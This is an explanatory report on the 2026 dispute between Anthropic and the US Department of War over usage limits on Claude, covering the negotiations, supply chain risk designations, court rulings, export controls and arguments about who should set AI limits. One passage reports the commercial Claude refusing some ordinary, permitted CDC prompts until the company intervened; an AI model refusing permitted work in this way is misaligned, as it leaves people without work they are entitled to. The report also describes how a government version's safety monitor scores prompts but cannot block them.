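# Can AI companies' usage policies and safety commitments stay independent of government pressure?

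## What company rules on AI cover, and how governments can press on them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a handful of other companies build the AI models that businesses, private users and governments use to write software, analyse documents and answer questions. Statutes cover only part of what people may do with these models, so the companies have written their own rules. Some rules restrict what customers may do, while others commit the company to how it will test a model, guard it against theft and decide whether to release it. Governments deal with both kinds as buyers and regulators, and sometimes object to them. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025) demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drop two restrictions on military use. The disagreement over contract wording became a test of whether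 a company can keep a rule that its government dislikes.

### Usage policies and safety commitments

A usage policy is a company's rules, usually part of its contract, on what customers may do with its model. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". A single prohibition like this is a use limit. The policies also prohibit national security, police and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it. OpenAI can grant a particular partner an exception and cut off customers who break the rules.

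Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has similar bans on designing weapons and on tracking people without their consent, and it lists facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" under the tracking ban. Read literally, the policy would rule out much of what a military wants. But Anthropic can write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, so the policy a government signs may differ from the one on a company's website. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the military version. As of January 2026, that version permitted uses including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous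 warfare.

A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or hold back its models. A safety framework is the document that sets out these promises for dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In each report, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

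Most frameworks rely on thresholds. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold is a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model reaches one, the company is supposed to release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the same promise: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

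Safety frameworks contain both commitments and weaker statements, so their exact wording matters. Anthropic describes its whole policy as voluntary. In it, the company says it "will" publish Risk Reports, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also recommends steps for the whole industry that it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

A usage policy usually affects a government as a customer, because it restricts what the government's own staff may do. Governments deal with safety commitments as regulators, or as states worried about what a new model might do in other hands. A military contract with Anthropic could in principle conflict with both a use limit and a safety commitment, because the company's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with its safety framework.

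### Where a limit can sit

A company can put a use limit in the contract, in software that watches the model, or in the model itself.

A limit in a contract is a promise by the customer. A company that discovers a breach can warn or suspend the customer. The contract doesn't change the model, so a customer who ignores the limit gets the same answers as one who respects it.

Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run alongside the model. They check prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use and can block an answer or raise an alarm in real time. A company can loosen them for people it trusts. Anthropic, for example, runs programmes in which users doing cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

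Developers shape the model's own behaviour through training, rewarding some responses and penalising others until the model tends to decline certain requests, whoever makes them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands the reasons will behave well in cases nobody foresaw.

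The commercial version of Claude has all of these protections, but Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has fewer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic has said it would not necessarily train its military models on the constitution. The two limits that the Department of War wanted removed therefore rested on the contract alone, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

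Another agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (the US public health agency), ran into a technical limit by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to refuse the agency anything, and the company worked with its partners to get the model working for it. A limit built into software or training takes effect without anyone choosing to invoke it, so it can be firmer than a written clause but can also block uses the company never meant to refuse.

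In a statement on its agreement with the Department of War, OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work and that its own approach offered better protection. OpenAI is comparing itself with competitors, but the idea of adding other safeguards to usage policies is sound enough. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI proposes combining contract restrictions with specifications of how the model should behave and, for riskier uses, with audit logs and programs that detect misuse. It is harder to say whether these safeguards would hold once a government runs the model on its own classified systems.

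### What independence means

In this report, independence means that a company can keep and enforce a rule the current government dislikes without facing an unlawful or ruinous penalty, while still obeying general law.

Losing a government sale does not make a company's policies less independent. Both sides in Anthropic's lawsuit accepted that the Department of War may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The contract was also small relative to Anthropic's business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). An order that every defence contractor stop dealing with the company is different, because the damage extends beyond the government's own purchases.

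A company that is free to turn down a government contract must still obey every statute that applies to it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act both impose duties on developers of the most capable models, and the companies keep those duties separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for its legal duties. Its safety framework also makes room for government restrictions by letting the company redact parts of a public Risk Report to comply with export controls or national security restrictions.

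Voluntary promises can become legal duties. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A company cannot withdraw a promise once a legislature has copied it into a statute, but this report does not count that as a loss of independence.

A company may also change its mind without being pressured. Anthropic would keep its independence if it dropped its limit on autonomous weapons because new tests showed that Claude had become reliable enough, but not if it did so to get off a blacklist. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applied, particularly when a large contract is at stake.

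### The means of pressure

Some of the ways in which a government can press on a company's rules are ordinary commerce. Others come close to punishment.

- It can buy, decline to buy, or stop buying. In February 2026 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, took the company off its government-wide contract list until a court stepped in.
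- It can attach conditions to the contract. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department of War contract for AI services include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limit set by the company. The General Services Administration sought a similar licence in an early draft of its own contract terms and then pulled back, as the law firm's alert Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.
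- It can exclude a company from supply chains. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets a US department shut a supplier out of certain systems on national security grounds. The narrower of the two laws that provide for it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), speaks of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary"; the broader is 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713). The Department of War used both against Anthropic.
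- It can issue compulsory orders. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to put them first. A company can object that it does not already make the product or that the terms are unreasonable, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, though the government may try to overrule it.
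- It can require a licence before a company exports a technology, or before a foreigner gets access to it.
- It can investigate and sue. California's attorney general, for example, can seek civil penalties from a developer that violates SB 53. Even an inquiry that finds nothing costs the company money and staff time.
- Officials can threaten in public or ask in private. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum in a meeting, and Trump attacked the company on social media three days later.

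A company can challenge some of these means in court, such as a designation or a licence order, but usually not a quiet request. A company that hopes for another government contract may comply with such a request before outsiders learn of it, so public disputes are a poor guide to how often governments get their way.

### Pressure runs both ways

The Department of War wanted an AI company to remove limits on the use of its models. Within four months, another part of the same administration was holding back two of that company's models.

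On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which government and industry would evaluate the most advanced models together. A week later Anthropic released two such models. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, went to the general public. Anthropic had already set its own limit on who should have such a system when it restricted an earlier Mythos model to about 50 partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

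On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented because it extended export controls to AI models and to merely providing access to them. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, without public rule-making beforehand. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. The essay adds that the law had not settled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad types a prompt and gets a reply.

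Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, so Americans lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. The Commerce Department then let a list of named organisations have Mythos 5 without a licence. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, which described this as the start of a regime giving Washington control over the release of frontier models. The department lifted its controls on June 30, after only eighteen days, but it had shown that it could stop a release with a letter.

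The episode is hard to classify under the definition of independence. Export regulations are general law, and a company doesn't give up its independence by obeying them. But this requirement applied to only one company and came in a secret letter. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts thought the aim was to keep Mythos from the Chinese government, while others complained that the department's process for reversing itself was opaque. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an order is ordinary regulation or pressure on a single firm unless officials give their reasons.

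There are broadly three views on who should set the limits. Anthropic holds that a developer may restrict its own product, and keep the restriction when a government objects, because it knows where the product fails and is responsible for upholding its own values. The Trump administration holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should choose among all lawful uses, and that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Abiri argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets should be settled by legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on one chief executive's courage. Companies do not always hold only one of these views. OpenAI writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, but in the same document it lists uses that it will not support for any government.

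## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for most of the next two years Anthropic's limits on its use caused no trouble. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented because both sides later filed their emails, memos and sworn statements with the courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found most of the facts undisputed.

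### Two years of cooperation

In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the department's agency for vetting contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In June the department and the General Services Administration approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In July Anthropic entered the agreement worth up to $200 million, under which it was to build AI into work across the department. In August the General Services Administration arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

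The limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were in force throughout, including when the department granted the clearance and signed the July agreement. According to the district court, government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the department's records identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

The military also came to depend on Claude. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, led the department's side of the later negotiation. He said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

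### The negotiation

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 with talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

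Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On January 15 he sent a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier.

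Anthropic also held that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This reason was harder to negotiate over because it gave the limits no obvious end date, whereas limits based on reliability can lapse when the model improves.

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had offered. The company was willing to consider exceptions to its limits. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get one. He described this as Anthropic wanting an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a military officer would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation, even if the supplier saw the call as a concession.

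Meanwhile both sides were making their case in public. Hegseth's January 9 order required any-lawful-use clauses in the department's AI contracts, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Later that month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Unnamed people gave reporters details of the talks, and reporters also quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

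An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the January 3 operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael later counted the question as another grievance against the company.

### February 24 to March 6, 2026

On Tuesday, February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. But he told them the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree to "all lawful uses".

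Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two actions if it did not agree. The department would immediately designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

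In a public statement on Thursday, February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that AI could undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", and that the technology could not perform some uses safely and reliably.

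At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that the United States would never allow "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" to dictate how its military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies that already used it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it was not helpful during that period, and warned of serious civil and criminal consequences.

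Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He ordered that the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months, until the military had moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

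The ban on commercial activity covered far more than military systems. Read literally, it would have stopped any company with a defence contract from renting office space to Anthropic.

Civilian agencies started to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued Anthropic stop-work orders.

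The department wrote its formal justification only after the two posts, in a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on Monday, March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations". He said the risk began as a "potentially manageable" business matter and rose as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, and used the talks for its own publicity, growing "increasingly hostile" in the press. He said it rose further when Anthropic questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed, during active military operations.

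On Tuesday, March 3, Hegseth signed two designations, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. The letter he signed under Section 3252 was much narrower than his post. It shut Anthropic out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, but it did not forbid defence contractors from doing other business with the company. It took effect at once, had no end date, and gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. Hegseth stated in the letter that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the district court found nothing in the department's records about what other measures it had considered.

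Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest contract draft with the department's lawyers, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached new contract language and said he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". In court, the government cited the continuing talks as evidence that it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements, but the judge thought the email was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

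On the same day, *The Information*, a technology news site, published a memo that Amodei had written to his staff on February 27. In it, he accused the department and OpenAI, which had just announced its own Pentagon deal, of lying about the safeguards they had agreed on. The emails between Michael and Amodei in the court record end on March 4, but the record contains no evidence linking the leak to the end of the talks.

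The department's Chief Information Officer then issued a memorandum ordering its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The order also covered the department's contractors and was to go into "all current and future contracts". The district court dates the memorandum to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed blog summary of the later appeals court opinion, dates it to March 6.

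### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the department had used two laws. Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) the sole power to review designations under Section 4713. Anthropic took the Section 3252 designation, along with Trump's directive and Hegseth's post, to the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin heard the case. The two courts reached opposite results:

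- **March 26:** Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued.
- **April 8:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it reviewed the case, but agreed to move quickly.
- **August 27:** Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its claim of retaliation, and set aside the Section 3252 designation.
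- **September 25:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

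After Lin's March injunction, the administration withdrew the blocked labels and allowed government staff and contractors to use Claude again, Broadband Breakfast reported from a court filing. After the D.C. Circuit ruled in April, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not win Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk. Lin's injunction did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other suppliers.

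On April 2, the government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In the D.C. case, the department gave Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, ten days after the company sued. Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The judges had already heard oral argument on May 19. The docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases, lists many briefs supporting Anthropic, including briefs from 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. It lists one brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First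 Policy Institute, a think tank.

### The end of Pentagon use

In early September, a week after Lin's final judgment, officials contradicted each other about Anthropic's status. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had briefly restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, made public comments about the company. The next day Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Michael was legally correct, because Lin had set aside only one of the two designations.

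On September 10, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. Vincent reported that the work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago". The department narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which had run out at the start of September.

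The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reprints the story in Spanish. A Korean account of the story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems with Claude built in. The claim that use has ended rests on the BBC report alone, but it fits the timetable Michael gave three weeks earlier.

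As of November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case and then rules for Anthropic, the Section 4713 designation stays in force. The Ninth Circuit appeal no longer has to wait for the D.C. ruling, and *WIRED* expected that litigation over both designations could go on for years.

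## The case for letting companies set and keep their own limits

Dozens of people and groups supported Anthropic in court through amicus briefs, which are arguments from interested outsiders, but not all of them backed its limits. Microsoft argued that Anthropic's products were a basic layer of its military offerings, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*. Twenty-two former high-ranking military officials opposed the designation, according to Newsday. Former CIA director Michael Hayden and others called its use against an American company a "dangerous precedent" in a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. Someone can hold all of these positions and still think Anthropic's limits were a mistake, so the number of supporters is better evidence of opposition to the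 punishment than of agreement on who should set the rules.

Five arguments support the stronger claim that a company may set a limit and keep it when a government objects.

### Knowledge of the product

Anthropic builds and tests Claude, so it should know more than a customer about where Claude fails. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, states that Claude can behave unpredictably and that an error in autonomous warfare could kill American troops or civilians. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

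Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, agrees about reliability but allows one exception. If a missile is already in the air and people cannot react in time, an automatic system may be the only defence.

Anthropic's knowledge has limits too. Its lawyers told the court that the company cannot see how the department uses Claude after deployment, and that the government runs its own tests before each deployment. Anthropic may know Claude's general weaknesses well but know little about how Claude performs inside a particular weapon system.

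A manufacturer's greater knowledge of its product also justifies a warning more easily than a ban, since the manufacturer could explain what the product does badly and let the buyer decide. To justify a ban, Anthropic needs the further moral premise that a company should not supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to kill people by mistake.

### Freedom to set terms

A seller may decide what it offers and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Former national security officials argued that Anthropic may configure its products "as it sees fit for lawful uses" and that the Department of War may refuse to buy them, in a brief quoted in Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). A group of former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to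 KVIA, a Texas television station.

Technology companies regard such terms as normal. Four trade associations explain in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercially available technology where they can, and that suppliers usually sell it on commercial terms. The associations warn that companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if a department can turn a dispute over those terms into a security designation.

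The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, concedes that a government choosing a supplier must consider the ethical limits the supplier places on its product. In the group's view, the department could have ended Anthropic's contract, but not shut the company out of unrelated work.

The Pentagon had another seller available, as OpenAI reached its own deal with it within hours of the talks collapsing, Fortune (2026) reported. But the trade associations also write that companies cannot simply uninstall and replace Claude, because code written with its help is embedded throughout their products. That strengthens their case that the designation did harm, but it also weakens the claim that an unhappy buyer can just switch. The department itself allowed up to six months for the change.

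### Conscience

People may refuse to take part in something they think wrong, even if it is legal and somebody else will do it. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) defended Anthropic on roughly these grounds. They wrote that the company's boundaries reflected "caution, not defiance" (quoted in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic*, 2026). They also argued that autonomous weapons "problematically obscure human agency" by moving responsibility from people to machines, according to Santa Clara University's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*. Making the weapons more accurate would not resolve that objection. Irpan also separates the moral objection from the technical one, and would prefer that fully autonomous weapons not exist.

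Anthropic does not go that far. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". So in Anthropic's case, the argument from conscience mostly supports the limit on surveillance. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" however well the technology works.

A company's limits might be defended as a matter of conscience. Anthropic's lawyers point out that the company is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a public benefit as well as profit. I would put more weight on the consciences of the people who work there. If each of them may refuse to do certain work, it is hard to see why they should lose that freedom by working together. But like conscientious objectors in a war, they would be entitled only to refuse to take part, not to stop others from doing the work.

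### Gaps in the law

An any-lawful-use clause protects Americans only as far as the law does. The fullest case that the law falls short is in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), by two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

One argument for letting companies set their own limits starts with data that the government buys. A phone app records where its user goes, a data broker collects the records from many apps, and an agency buys them from the broker. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain records from communications and computing providers, but it does not cover brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had bought location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its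 staff needed only internal approval to search the data.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency reads the decision as a narrow one that does not address purchases of location data.

Until recently, an agency with a lot of location data still had to work out whose phones it came from. AI can match names to devices and combine people's movements with their browsing records and social media posts. The ACLU and CDT write that it can process in moments what would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. Irpan argues that this labour used to protect people, because collating everything the government held on one citizen took too much work to do often.

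The groups also worry that officials sometimes decide in secret what "lawful" means. For nearly a decade the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a statute covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials had secretly interpreted "relevant" to include nearly all domestic call records.

ACLU and CDT are advocates, but they rely heavily on government documents, and their account of the gap in the law is convincing. Still, a company that fills such a gap chooses how much of it to fill, and Anthropic may not have drawn its line in the right place. In a footnote, ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. They write that this "invites important questions" about how the company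 defines mass surveillance.

### Punishment and silence

Several free speech and technology groups argue in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) that if the government punishes one company for warning about a technology, others may keep their warnings to themselves. They want the public to be able to debate AI surveillance "without fear of punishment". More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees also wrote that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness, as Zeff reports in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* (2026).

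The evidence on whether anyone has fallen silent is mixed. Dozens of groups spoke up for Anthropic, and Irpan considered the risk to his career and signed anyway. But the OpenAI and Google employees signed only as individuals, and neither company is on the list of supporters that Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit in April, although Google owns at least a tenth of Anthropic. Either fear or competition for the same contracts could explain their absence.

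FIRE et al. also argue that Claude's training expresses its makers' values, so forcing Anthropic to change the model's answers would be compelled speech. This argument applies better to refusals trained into a model than to the contract terms the department wanted removed.

Anthropic's supporters disagree about how far protection from retaliation should go. Irpan thinks cancelling the contract would have been fine. FIRE et al. suggest in a footnote that even cancellation would be suspect if officials did it to punish the company's speech. That position is in tension with freedom of contract, since a government might struggle to drop a supplier that had publicly criticised it.

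### How long each argument lasts

Each argument combines a claim about the facts with a claim about what is right, and different events would end it.

| Argument | Factual premise | Moral premise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | The model is too unreliable for the use, and its developer is best placed to know | A company should not supply a product for a use in which it expects dangerous mistakes | Better models and tests that prove it |
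| Freedom to set terms | The government can buy a comparable model elsewhere | Buyer and seller may each refuse a deal | The loss of other suppliers |
| Conscience | The company's product would contribute to the act | Nobody should have to take part in what they think wrong | A change in the company's convictions |
| Gaps in the law | AI makes possible mass surveillance that the law does not prevent | Such surveillance is wrong even where it is legal | Laws that prevent it |
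| Punishment and silence | Punishing one company deters others from speaking | The public should hear warnings from people who build the technology | Secure protection for those who speak |

Amodei tied the weapons limit to what AI can do "today". He also wanted proper oversight and guardrails, so a better model would meet only part of his condition. Anthropic released stronger models in June, and evidence about the February models doesn't show whether the new ones are reliable enough. If tests eventually show that they are, and the oversight exists, Anthropic should drop the limit or admit that its objection is moral.

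Better models make the surveillance argument stronger, because they can build fuller profiles of more people. Some of the present danger comes from errors. American police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken facial recognition matches, according to the ACLU and CDT. More accurate systems would reduce those errors, but would also make it easier to track everyone else.

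### The objection that companies gain a veto

The main objection to letting companies set their own limits is that it lets private executives, whom voters did not elect and cannot remove, overrule public policy. Amodei would be doing this if his company could forbid a use that Congress has allowed. The objection does not depend on whether the limits are wise.

Anthropic's lawyers say the company could not veto a military operation even if it wanted to, because it has no access to Claude once the department has deployed it. That addresses the fear that Anthropic would interfere in a particular operation, but not the complaint about policy, since Anthropic did want its limits to change what the department did with Claude.

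Amodei's public reply is better. He had deferred to the department on military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) added that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the move. A company has little veto over a customer it is helping to switch suppliers. The reply is less persuasive if officers have to ask the company for exceptions, because the company then has a say in individual operations. A fixed limit avoids that problem but is less flexible.

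But the reply assumes that the department can find another capable supplier. Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to "stand together" in refusing the department's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. If every capable supplier had refused, the department would have had no replacement. If each company had tested its models and found them unreliable, their agreement would have been good evidence that the weapons limit was right. But their agreement on surveillance would have been a moral judgment by a few executives, with the effect of a national ban. Each company could still claim the right to refuse, but to answer the veto objection, they would also have to accept that elected lawmakers could fund a public model or override the refusal by general law.

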